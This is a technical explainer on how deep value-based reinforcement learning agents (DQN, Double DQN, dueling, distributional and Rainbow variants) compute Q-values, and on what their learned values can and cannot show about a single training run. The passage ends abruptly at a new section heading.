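# Interpreting the learned values of deep reinforcement learning agents, and what a single training run can show

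## What does a value-based agent learn?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. After acting, the agent receives a number as its reward, rather than the right answer, and adjusts its behavior. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent learns by adjusting a neural network with many layers. Since the 2010s, such agents have learned to play video games from raw pixels and to make simulated robots run. A value-based agent's network estimates how much future reward each available action will bring, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

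At every step, a value-based agent's network estimates the value of each available action. Researchers trying to explain what a trained network is doing may interpret these estimates as the agent's view of its situation. They have also mapped which parts of the input the estimates depend on and examined the activity of the intermediate layers. In all of this work, the network being studied comes from one run of a training procedure that involves a good deal of chance. A second run would produce a different network, and it would take separate evidence to show whether an explanation of the first also applies to the second.

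### States, rewards and values

At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, such as a game screen or the joint angles of a robot. It takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$, which is a single number, and moves to the next state $s'$. In an Atari game the reward is the change in score. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. A reward $k$ steps away shrinks by a factor $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The sum of these shrunken rewards is the return:

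$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* that discounting by $\gamma$ is like giving the agent a probability of $1-\gamma$ of dying at each step, after which it earns nothing more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now.

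The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, whether or not $\pi$ would choose it, and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better or worse taking that action is than following $\pi$ in that state. The agent has only estimates of these quantities, and a Q-value is its estimate of the action value for a given state and action. The greedy action is the one with the highest Q-value.

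### From the Bellman equation to an update

Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the best expected return that any policy could achieve after taking $a$ in $s$. The return splits into the reward that arrives now and everything after it: $R_t = r_t + \gamma R_{t+1}$. Everything after it starts from $s'$, and the best that an agent can do there is to take the action with the highest $Q^*$. So

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right].$$

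This is the Bellman optimality equation. $Q^*$ stands on both sides, so the equation is a consistency condition and gives no direct way to compute anything. Q-learning gets a procedure out of it. The agent takes one action, observes the transition $(s, a, r, s')$, and works out the right-hand side from its current estimates. This gives a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

If the estimates were correct, $y$ would on average equal $Q(s,a)$. Where they differ, the agent moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, $\alpha$ being the learning rate:

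$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,].$$

In this example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a three-cell corridor and can step left or right. Stepping right out of cell 3 ends the episode and gives a reward of 1. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and stepping left in cell 1 leaves the agent where it is. We set $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and start every Q-value at zero.

Suppose the agent happens to walk straight to the exit. The first two steps change nothing, because the reward and the next cell's estimates are all 0. The last step has no next state, so the target is just the reward, 1, and "right in cell 3" moves halfway there, from 0 to 0.5. On a second walk, the step from cell 2 to cell 3 still has a reward of 0, but the best Q-value in cell 3 is now 0.5. The target is therefore $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and "right in cell 2" moves halfway there, to 0.225. Each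 walk carries information about the reward back one cell, so it reaches cell 1 only on the third walk, when the target is $0.9 \times 0.225 = 0.2025$ and the new estimate is about 0.101.

With enough walks, and enough experiments with stepping left, the numbers settle at these values:

| Cell | Left | Right | State value (always going right) | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.081 |
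| 2 | 0.729 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.19 |

After the third walk the greedy action is "right" in every cell, so the agent walks the corridor perfectly, even though its estimate for cell 1 is an eighth of the correct 0.81. To behave well, the agent only needs Q-values that rank the actions correctly. The differences between actions can also be small. In the table, a wrong step in cell 2 lowers the value by only 19 per cent, because the agent just loses the time it takes to walk back. With a discount of 0.99 it would lower the value by 2 per cent, so most of a Q-value reflects how good the state is whatever the agent does next.

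Blumenthal and colleagues note that for a table like this one, Q-learning converges to the optimal values as long as the agent keeps sampling every action in every state. But the target $y$ is built from the agent's own estimates, so it changes as the network learns, unlike the fixed labels in supervised learning. A Q-value far from any reward is therefore trained mostly on other predictions.

### The deep Q-network

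A table with a row for every state is unworkable when each state is an image. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a Q-network, a neural network with weights $\theta$ that takes in a state and outputs one Q-value per action, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states. They tested it on seven Atari games. "DQN" usually refers to the version that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), which later variants modify piece by piece. They tested that version on 49 games with the same design and settings, training a separate network for each game.

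The raw input is a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues reduced each frame to brightness alone, shrank it to 84 by 84, and stacked the last four, since a single image cannot show which way a ball is moving. The stack goes through three convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across the image and so respond to a local pattern wherever it appears. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8, the second has 64 of 4 by 4, and the third has 64 of 3 by 3. A layer of 512 units, each connected to every output of the third layer, combines the results. The final layer has one output for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The network received no labels for objects such as balls or paddles, and its layers learned to detect features because those features helped to predict reward.

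Training is a loop:

1. The agent runs the current stack of frames through the network and takes the greedy action, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it acts at random. This is the agent's only way of exploring. $\varepsilon$ starts at 1, falls to 0.1 over the first million frames and stays there.
2. The transition goes into a replay buffer, a store of the most recent million frames.
3. The agent draws 32 stored transitions at random and computes a target $y$ for each, using an older copy of the network, the target network, with weights $\theta^-$.
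4. A step of gradient descent changes $\theta$ so as to shrink the squared gap between targets and Q-values.
5. Every so many updates, the current weights overwrite those of the target network.

The quantity that step 4 reduces is the loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

It is the corridor update again, with network weights where the table entries were.

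DQN uses a replay buffer and a target network because training tends to become unstable without them. Successive frames are nearly identical, which makes them poor training data when taken in order. The agent's actions also affect its training data. If the greedy action is "left", the agent sees and trains on mostly the left side of the screen, until the preferred action flips and the data flip with it. The replay buffer reduces both problems by drawing training examples at random from a long memory. The target network addresses a different feedback loop. Raising the Q-value of one state often raises those of the next state too, which raises the target and calls for a further increase. Computing targets from old weights delays this feedback. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely without replay. Even with both devices, DQN lacks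 the general convergence guarantee of tabular Q-learning.

Some of the training settings affect what this agent's Q-values mean. Mnih and colleagues clipped every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scoring. The Q-values therefore estimate future clipped reward rather than points, and the agent cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones. The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward loses nearly two thirds of its weight over 100 steps. Because the agent chose an action only on every fourth frame, 100 steps is about seven seconds of play at 60 frames a second.

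The results were striking for 2015. After 50 million frames per game, about 38 days of play, DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games and passed 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29.

### Agents that learn the policy directly

Many deep reinforcement learning agents are not value-based. Policy-gradient methods train a network to output the policy itself, a probability for each action. The best known is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). A PPO agent plays with its current policy, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and then makes the actions with positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than, typically, 20 per cent per round. The agent also learns a state value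 $V(s)$ to estimate advantages, but it can play without it. This difference matters a lot for interpretation. A DQN agent uses its value estimates to pick actions, so an error in them can directly cause a wrong move. A PPO agent has no Q-value for each action to read, and its state value can affect behaviour only by shaping the policy during training.

### Two meanings of "learned values"

In discussions of trained agents, the phrase "learned values" has two meanings. Often it means the agent's value estimates. Mnih and colleagues plotted these for a moment in the game Pong. As the ball approaches, all actions have values of about 0.7. Shortly afterwards, "up" is still high but "down" has fallen to −0.9, because moving down would miss the ball and lose a point. The network outputs these estimates directly, so anyone with the weights can read them off and check their accuracy by comparing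 them with the rewards that follow.

People also use "values" to mean what an agent pursues, as they do when talking about a person's values, but no output of the network corresponds to this. In the game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would get behind the wall and knock out bricks from there. Kumaran and Hassabis call this a surprisingly far-sighted strategy, and perhaps it is, but the network computes only a handful of numbers for moving a paddle. "It is trying to dig a tunnel" is a hypothesis about why the moves come in that order, and other explanations are possible. Atari games are very regular, and Avery, Kenney and colleagues point out in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that training on them can produce policies that amount to a memorised sequence of actions.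 In familiar states, such a policy may look just like a strategic one.

The corridor example has the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent with the finished table goes right from every cell, and the table is consistent with the agent pursuing reward, the exit or simply rightward motion. Telling these apart requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the environment or the network, such as moving the reward to the left end. This agent would keep walking right until enough new updates had overwritten the old Q-values. That counts against saying that it pursues reward as such, even though its Q-values were only ever estimates of future reward. Any claim about what an agent pursues is a similar inference from its behaviour, its Q-values or the inside of its network, and the strength of the claim depends on which alternatives have been ruled out.

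### One agent, or the procedure that produced it

A training procedure consists of the algorithm, the network design, the settings and the environment. It does not specify the random seed, a number that determines the initial weights, the exploratory actions and the draws from the replay buffer. A training run executes the procedure once, with one seed, and produces one trained agent. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved during a run. One run can produce dozens of checkpoints, but they cannot replace separate runs because they share a history.

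Avery and colleagues describe a training procedure as a distribution over policies, with each retraining a new draw. By probing one trained network, a researcher can establish as firmly as she likes that its Q-value for "down" drops when the ball is above the paddle. But the claim that DQN learns to track the ball in Pong is about the distribution, so her network is only one draw, however thoroughly she has studied it.

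Readers can easily confuse a claim about one trained agent with a claim about the training procedure, partly because published error bars can describe either. The error bars on Mnih and colleagues' 2015 scores show the spread over 30 evaluation episodes with different starting conditions, so they reflect luck in playing the game but not luck in training. When Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO, they trained with three seeds on each of seven simulated robotics tasks. Three seeds are few, but the averages do describe the training procedure.

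Which claim matters depends on who is asking. An investigator reconstructing an accident needs to know why that particular agent acted as it did, so other training runs are irrelevant. Someone who runs a fleet of self-driving cars and regularly retrains the software needs explanations that still hold after retraining. Avery and colleagues imagine an explanation system that infers from a car's behaviour that a stop sign makes it stop. That may be true of the car, but if the same training procedure can also produce agents that drive on or turn right at the sign, the explanation may be wrong after the next update.

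## How do value-based agents differ in design and training?

DQN combines a target formula, a source of training data, a network architecture and an output format, and researchers can change each one separately. Since 2015 they have changed all four, mostly one at a time and mostly to fix a particular weakness. The resulting agents compute the Q-value in different ways, and in some of them the Q-value estimates a different quantity. A researcher examining a trained agent needs to know which variant it is, or she may look for components it lacks and misinterpret others.

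### Changing the target

When DQN computes $\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$, the target network does two jobs. It picks the best next action, and it supplies that action's value. Both jobs use the same numbers, so an estimate that happens to be too high tends to win the maximum and then goes straight into the target. To break this link, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, gave the first job to the current network, the one in training. Their agent, Double DQN, uses the target

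$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big).$$

Suppose two actions in $s'$ each have a true value of 0.5. The current network estimates their values as 0.6 and 0.4, and the target network estimates them as 0.45 and 0.55. DQN uses 0.55, the target network's higher estimate. Double DQN picks the first action because the current network ranks it higher, then uses the target network's estimate for that action, 0.45.

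Double DQN uses the target network that DQN already has, so it adds no weights. A trained Double DQN agent has the same layers and output units as a DQN agent, and only the values of its weights differ. The online and target networks are far from independent, since the target network is an old copy of the online one.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, went back to the older tabular method behind Double DQN, which trains two separate estimates. Their network ends in two output heads, each with a full set of Q-values. The target for the first head is

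$$y_1 = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta_1^-);\, \theta_2^-\big),$$

and the second head's target swaps the roles. Each head trains on its own random batch, and the agent acts on the average of the two. With five training runs per game on 57 Atari games, this agent beat Double DQN on 47 of them. Its aggregate score was 31 per cent higher. A version with two fully separate networks gained less, 23 per cent.

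This agent gives an interpreter something new, two Q-values for every action. The gap between them isn't a reliable measure of confidence, and the two heads can't stand in for two separate training runs, because in the standard version they start from identical weights, share every hidden layer and draw on the same replay buffer. If the shared layers don't represent something, it probably won't affect either head's Q-values.

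Multi-step targets address a different weakness. In the corridor, news of the reward travelled back only one cell per walk. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, a paper that combined six changes to DQN, write the multi-step remedy as a target that adds up $n$ observed rewards before it turns to an estimate:

$$y = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a';\theta^-).$$

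With $n = 3$, the first walk through the corridor gives "right in cell 1" a target of $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$, and the estimate moves halfway there, to 0.405.

Multi-step targets make Q-values harder to interpret because the maximum applies only after $n$ steps. The rewards before that come from whatever the agent did, including random moves, and an older policy may have chosen those moves because the transitions come from a replay buffer. With $n = 3$, a Q-value roughly estimates the return from taking an action, behaving for two steps as the agent used to behave, and then acting greedily. An interpreter can't determine $n$ from the trained network and has to look it up in the training settings.

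### Deep SARSA, which learns from the next action taken

Q-learning is an off-policy method. It estimates the value of one policy, the greedy one, while the agent follows another that sometimes acts at random. SARSA is on-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of the policy the agent is actually following, exploration and all. The name lists what goes into an update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Deep SARSA does this with a Q-network. In its target, the next action $a'$ that the agent really took replaces the maximum:

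$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a').$$

A close relative, Expected SARSA, averages over the actions that the policy might take next:

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a').$$

As Nagarajan and colleagues point out, Q-learning is the special case of this formula in which $\pi$ is the greedy policy.

Suppose the agent in the corridor acts at random half the time, so that it steps the wrong way a quarter of the time. Q-learning still converges to 0.81 for "right in cell 1", but SARSA converges to about 0.70 because its estimate includes the effect of the random steps the agent will take later. If the agent acts at random only one step in ten, SARSA's estimate rises to 0.79.

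Both methods end up with the same greedy action here, but they can differ. The textbook example is a path along the edge of a cliff. Q-learning values the edge as if the agent will never again take a random step, so the shortest path looks best. SARSA's estimates include the falls that random steps cause, so the agent may learn to take a longer route. Low Q-values near the edge of a SARSA agent's map therefore don't necessarily mean that the place is bad for an agent that takes no random steps. They may only reflect how often this agent fell in training. If someone turns off the random steps for deployment, the Q-values describe a policy that the agent no longer follows.

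On-policy learning is also poorly suited to a large replay buffer, because earlier policies chose the next actions stored in it. Expected SARSA avoids this problem by using the current policy's action probabilities instead of the stored next action.

### Changing the training data and the exploration

DQN draws its training examples uniformly from the replay buffer, although it may already predict most of them well. Prioritised replay draws a transition more often if the gap between its target and its Q-value was large when the agent last trained on it:

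$$p \propto \big|\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\, \big|^{\omega}.$$

The exponent $\omega$ sets how strongly the gap affects the chance of drawing a transition. At $\omega = 0$, every transition is equally likely, as in DQN. At $\omega = 0.5$, which Hessel and colleagues used, the agent draws a transition twice as often if its gap is four times as large. New transitions get the highest priority so that the agent trains on them soon. Drawing transitions with large gaps more often would bias the estimates toward them, so the method shrinks the updates from transitions it draws often. Hessel and colleagues gradually strengthened this correction over training.

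Prioritised replay ranks past experiences by how badly the network predicted them, without changing the network's design. These priorities could help a researcher find an agent's weak spots, but they are stored in the replay buffer, so they are lost unless someone saves the buffer along with the weights. A high priority can also be misleading. If a reward depends on chance, the prediction error stays large however well the network has learned the average, so the experience keeps being replayed even when there is little left to learn from it.

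PQN (parallelised Q-network), a more recent algorithm, uses neither a replay buffer nor a target network. Someone interpreting a PQN agent therefore has only one set of weights to examine, without stored experience or an older copy of the weights to compare them with.

The agent also influences its own training data through exploration. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make many correct moves before the first reward arrives, and an agent that explores by occasionally pressing a random button will hardly ever string them together. Noisy layers move the randomness from the buttons into the weights. An ordinary layer with input $x$ computes $b + Wx$. A noisy layer computes

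$$(b + Wx) + \big(b_{\text{noisy}} \odot \epsilon^b + (W_{\text{noisy}} \odot \epsilon^w)\,x\big),$$

where $\epsilon^b$ and $\epsilon^w$ are random numbers and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training adjusts $b_{\text{noisy}}$ and $W_{\text{noisy}}$, which set how much the noise matters. The network can learn to suppress the noise, and it can do so sooner in some parts of the game than in others. The agent then takes the greedy action at every step, and its exploration comes from the noise in the Q-values.

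Such an agent has a second set of learned weights, which DQN lacks, and its output changes slightly each time the noise changes. To report a single Q-value for a state, an interpreter must either set the noise to zero or average over many draws, and the two results can differ because the network is not linear. The size of the noise may not reflect the agent's uncertainty, because training shaped it only by reducing the loss, and nothing in the method forces it to match the actual error.

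### Splitting the Q-value inside the network

In many states, the agent's choice of action hardly matters. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the driving game Enduro, where steering left or right matters only when a collision is near. They also measured a Double DQN agent trained on the game Seaquest and found an average state value of about 15 and an average gap of about 0.04 between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. With a gap that size, an error of 0.3 per cent in a single Q-value is enough to change the greedy action.

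The dueling network therefore computes the common level and the differences separately. It keeps DQN's convolutional layers and then splits into two streams, each with its own hidden layer of 512 units. One stream outputs a single number $V(s)$, and the other outputs a number $A(s,a)$ for each action. Simply adding them would leave the split arbitrary. If $V$ went up by 5 and every $A$ went down by 5, all the Q-values would stay the same, and the training loss depends only on the Q-values. Wang and colleagues fixed the split by subtracting the mean of the $A$ outputs:

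$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. They also considered subtracting the largest $A$ in place of the mean, which would make $V$ equal to the greedy action's Q-value. They preferred the mean because they expected steadier training from it, at the cost that $V$ is the average of the Q-values rather than a true state value.

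Of the features in these variants, the two streams most obviously help interpretation, because each can be studied separately. Wang and colleagues drew a saliency map for each. Since $V$ is the same for every action, the greedy action depends only on the advantage stream. An explanation of why a trained agent went left rather than right can therefore leave out the value stream, but an explanation of how it learned to do so must include it, because the value stream contributed to every target during training.

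With a value stream, an update for one action also changes $V$, and therefore the Q-values of all the other actions in that state. In a plain Q-network, the update affects the other actions' Q-values only through the shared hidden layers.

Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, obtain a similar sharing with no second stream at all. Their mean-expansion layer has no weights to learn. It sits behind DQN's old output layer, takes the $n$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that this layer produces, one per action, and adds a multiple of their mean to each:

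$$Q(s,a_i) = z_i + k \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j.$$

If two actions have $z = (3, 1)$ and $k = 2$, the mean is 2, so the layer adds 4 to each number and the Q-values are 7 and 5. The actions still differ by 2, but the weights only had to produce 3 and 1. Smaller numbers should take fewer updates to reach, because a network's first outputs lie near zero and each update is small. With $k = 0$ the agent is plain DQN. The main experiments set $k$ equal to the number of actions.

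With the layer, updating one action's Q-value also changes the others. Suppose again that there are two actions and $k = 2$, this time with the values stored in a table and a learning rate of 0.1. The target for the first action is 1 above its Q-value. Ordinary Q-learning would raise that Q-value by 0.1 and leave the other alone. With the layer, $z_1$ rises by 0.2 and $z_2$ by 0.1, so the Q-values rise by 0.5 and 0.4. Most of the change goes into the level that the actions share. This also suggests why a very large $k$ is dangerous. On a simulated moon-landing task, with 120 training runs for each setting, some values of $k$ beat plain DQN, but performance fell sharply when $k$ was too large.

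Nagarajan and colleagues trained each agent five times on each of 57 Atari games, for 50 million steps per run. DQN with the new layer reached plain DQN's best aggregate score in just under 20 million steps. They also added the layer to IQN, a distributional agent described below, and it reached IQN's best score after 33.75 million steps. In most games the gap between the two best actions grew relative to the size of the Q-values, and overestimation fell in all 57 games. A rival method, regularised dueling, did better still. It keeps the two streams but drops the subtraction of the mean and adds a penalty on large outputs.

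In the same experiments, the ordinary dueling network did no better than plain DQN, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had reported. The 2026 version of DQN uses a different loss and a newer optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that dueling may have helped mainly in the older set-up, though they say a firm conclusion would need more tuning. "DQN" in a 2026 paper therefore differs somewhat from the 2015 training procedure, and an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

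The vector $z$ is the new object to interpret. The differences between its entries equal the differences between the Q-values, so they show which action the agent will take and by how wide a margin. The absolute sizes of the entries do not estimate future reward, though, so someone who mistook the last layer with learned weights for the output would misread every value.

### Predicting a distribution of returns

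All the agents described so far estimate one number for each action, its expected return. Two actions can have the same expected return even if their possible returns are very different. For example, one action might always give a return of 0.5, while another gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. Distributional agents estimate how likely each possible return is.

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced the first of the deep distributional agents, C51, in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It works with a fixed grid of possible returns, which *Plasticine* (2025) writes as

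$$z_i = V_{\min} + (i-1)\,\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}{N-1}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,N.$$

A usual choice is 51 points from −10 to 10, which lie 0.4 apart. For each action the network outputs a score $f_i$ for every point, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i(s,a) = \frac{e^{f_i(s,a)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(s,a)}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_i z_i\, p_i(s,a).$$

A game with 18 actions therefore needs 918 outputs where DQN has 18. The Q-value is the mean of the distribution.

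To build a target, C51 takes the next state's distribution for the action with the highest mean, multiplies every grid point by $\gamma$ and adds the reward. The moved points no longer lie on the grid, so C51 splits each one's probability between the two nearest grid points, giving more to the closer one. For example, with a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the point at 2 moves to 2.98, so the grid points at 2.8 and 3.2 receive 55 and 45 per cent of its probability. Training reduces the mismatch between this target and the predicted distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

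The grid caps Q-values at 10, even where the true return is higher. Hessel and colleagues found that their agents' discounted returns often exceeded this cap.

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) introduced QR-DQN in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. It learns returns for fixed probabilities, whereas C51 learns probabilities for fixed returns. For each action, QR-DQN outputs $N = 200$ numbers $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, each assigned an equal share of the probability. The number $\theta_i$ estimates the quantile at $\hat\tau_i = (2i-1)/(2N)$, which is the return that a fraction $\hat\tau_i$ of outcomes fall below. The action's Q-value is the average of the 200 numbers.

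The simplest form of the update shows why this works. For each target $y$,

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\,\big(\hat\tau_i - \mathbb{1}[\,y < \theta_i\,]\big),$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the target lies below $\theta_i$ and as 0 otherwise. Take an estimate of the 90 per cent quantile. A target above it pushes it up by $0.9\alpha$, and a target below it pushes it down by only $0.1\alpha$. The pushes balance when nine targets in ten fall below the estimate, which is what a 90 per cent quantile means. In the deep version, the loss for a gap $u$ between target and estimate is

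$$\rho_\tau(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}[u<0]\big|\; L(u),$$

where $L$ grows with the square of small gaps and in a straight line for larger ones. The agent compares each of its 200 numbers with each of the 200 in the target.

QR-DQN needs no preset range of returns, so its Q-values have no upper limit. It also has firmer theoretical support than C51. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For a fixed policy, each exact distributional update multiplies this distance between any two sets of estimates by at most $\gamma$. Quantile regression works toward a small Wasserstein distance, whereas C51's loss has no such guarantee. On 57 Atari games, Dabney and colleagues found that QR-DQN learned about as fast as an agent with prioritised replay and finished with better scores. Their training curves average three runs, but their test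 curves come from a single run.

In 2018 Dabney and other colleagues followed this with implicit quantile networks, or IQN. Here the fraction $\tau$ is an input. The network takes a state and any $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and outputs that quantile of the return, $Z_\tau(s,a)$, for every action. To choose an action, the agent draws $K$ fractions at random and averages the results:

$$Q(s,a) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Z_{\tau_k}(s,a).$$

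An IQN agent can estimate any quantile of the return. Its Q-value varies slightly with the quantile fractions sampled, so an interpreter should use the same fractions when comparing two states or two networks.

C51, QR-DQN and the standard form of IQN learn a full distribution of returns but choose the action with the highest mean, so most explanations of their choices in terms of risk would be wrong. If an agent avoided an action with a small chance of disaster, the disaster mattered only as far as it lowered the mean. Dabney and colleagues stress that the distribution describes randomness in the game and the policy, not uncertainty about the estimate itself. A wide distribution therefore doesn't show that the estimate is uncertain, and a badly trained network can output a narrow distribution far from the true returns.

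It is a little puzzling that learning the rest of the return distribution helps if only the mean affects the choice of action. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists possible reasons, including steadier targets during training and a richer set of predictions for the network to learn from. The second reason would matter for interpretation, because it suggests that the hidden layers may hold information the agent never uses to choose actions.

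Later work used C51's output format without trying to learn the distribution of returns. *Stop Regressing* (2024), by Farebrother and colleagues, treats value learning as classification. The network outputs probabilities over a grid of values, as in C51, but the target distribution can be built from DQN's single-number target $y$. The Two-Hot method divides all the probability between the two grid points next to $y$ so that the mean is $y$. HL-Gauss spreads it over more neighbouring points in a bell shape. Training minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

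A network trained with Two-Hot or HL-Gauss can look exactly like C51, but its histogram means something different. Suppose a game ends in a coin flip for a reward of 1 or 0, and the grid is fine enough to show the difference. In the state just before the flip, C51 and a Two-Hot network both learn two peaks, at 0 and 1. One step earlier, with $\gamma = 0.99$, C51 still has two peaks, at 0 and 0.99, but the Two-Hot network has a single peak near 0.495 because its target averages the two outcomes. Its histogram therefore shows almost nothing about the risk ahead. With HL-Gauss, part of the histogram's width comes from the bell curve the designer chose.

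### Rainbow

Hessel and colleagues' Rainbow agent combines six of these changes: Double DQN's way of choosing the next action, prioritised replay, dueling streams, multi-step targets, C51's distributions and noisy layers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends viewing these parts as repairs for different failures rather than as a list of tricks. That view is a good guide to why the parts exist, but a less reliable one to what they mean in the finished agent, because several of them change when combined.

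Rainbow's training target is a distribution computed over three steps. Rainbow adds up three discounted rewards, uses the current network to choose the action in the state that follows, and takes the target network's distribution for that action. It then shrinks and shifts that distribution and projects it onto the grid. Its prioritised replay ranks transitions by the KL loss instead of the difference between a predicted value and its target, so its priorities are not comparable with those from a simpler agent.

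The dueling streams change the most. Each now outputs scores for all 51 grid points, and the network combines them before the softmax:

$$p_i(s,a) = \frac{\exp\big(v_i(s) + a_i(s,a) - \bar a_i(s)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(v_j(s) + a_j(s,a) - \bar a_j(s)\big)},$$

where $\bar a_i(s)$ is the mean of $a_i(s,a)$ over the actions. In a plain dueling network, $V$ and the centred advantages are amounts of reward that add up to the Q-value. In Rainbow the two streams add up to scores, and the softmax then mixes all of them together. The Q-value no longer splits into a value part and an advantage part. The greedy action, too, now depends on both streams, so the shortcut of studying the advantage stream alone stops working.

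Design changes can also interact during training. When Wang and colleagues added prioritised replay to their dueling network, the agent trained more often on transitions with large errors. These produce large gradients, so the team had to retune the learning rate and the limit on gradient size. An explanation of an agent with one change may therefore fail on an agent that combines that change with five others.

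In the table, "one Q-value" means one number per action.

| Variant | Changed part | Output format | Consequence for explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Baseline | One Q-value | Q-values are direct outputs and estimate the return from greedy play |
| Double DQN | Target: current network chooses, target network evaluates | One Q-value | No new object inside; only the numbers differ |
| Deep Double Q-learning | Two trained heads, each evaluating the other's choice | Two Q-values per action | The heads can disagree, but they share layers and data |
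| Multi-step DQN | Target: $n$ observed rewards before the estimate | One Q-value | Q-values partly reflect older and random behaviour |
| Deep SARSA | Target: the next action taken replaces the maximum | One Q-value | Q-values include the cost of exploration in training |
| Prioritised replay | Choice of training examples | One Q-value | Priorities show poorly predicted experiences, if someone saved the buffer |
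| PQN | No replay buffer or target network | One Q-value | No stored experience or older copy to inspect |
| Noisy layers | Learned noise in the weights | One Q-value, varying with the noise | Fix or average the noise before reading anything |
| Dueling network | Separate value and advantage streams | One Q-value | The advantage stream alone settles the greedy action |
| Mean-expansion layer | Fixed layer after the old output layer | One Q-value | The layer before it shows the ranking but not the level |
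| C51 | Learned probabilities on a fixed grid | 51 probabilities per action | Shows chance in the returns, within preset limits; the agent acts on the mean |
| Classification loss (Two-Hot, HL-Gauss) | Single-number target spread over a grid | Probabilities on a grid | Resembles C51, but the width is not the spread of returns |
| QR-DQN | Learned returns with fixed probabilities | 200 quantiles per action | As C51, without the preset limits |
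| IQN | Quantile fraction as an extra input | One quantile per action for each fraction | Any quantile is available; fix the fractions when comparing |
| Rainbow | Six of the changes above | 51 probabilities per action, varying with the noise | The two streams no longer add up to the Q-value |

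## Can Q-values be read as forecasts of reward?

A Q-value looks like a testable forecast of reward. If the network outputs 7 for "left", an observer can make the agent go left, let it play on, and compare the sum of its discounted rewards with 7. Because a Q-value estimates an average, the test usually requires many playthroughs from the same state.

Whether a Q-value is an accurate forecast depends on how the agent acts after the first action. In their work on Deep Double Q-learning, Nagarajan and colleagues compare a Q-value with the return from the agent's own later play. Here $g_Q$ is the policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value according to the network, and $q_{g_Q}(s,a)$ is the true expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $g_Q$ from then on. The network overestimates if $Q(s,a) > q_{g_Q}(s,a)$. By this standard, an agent that plays badly can still have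 accurate Q-values if they match the low returns it gets.

### Why the estimates come out too high

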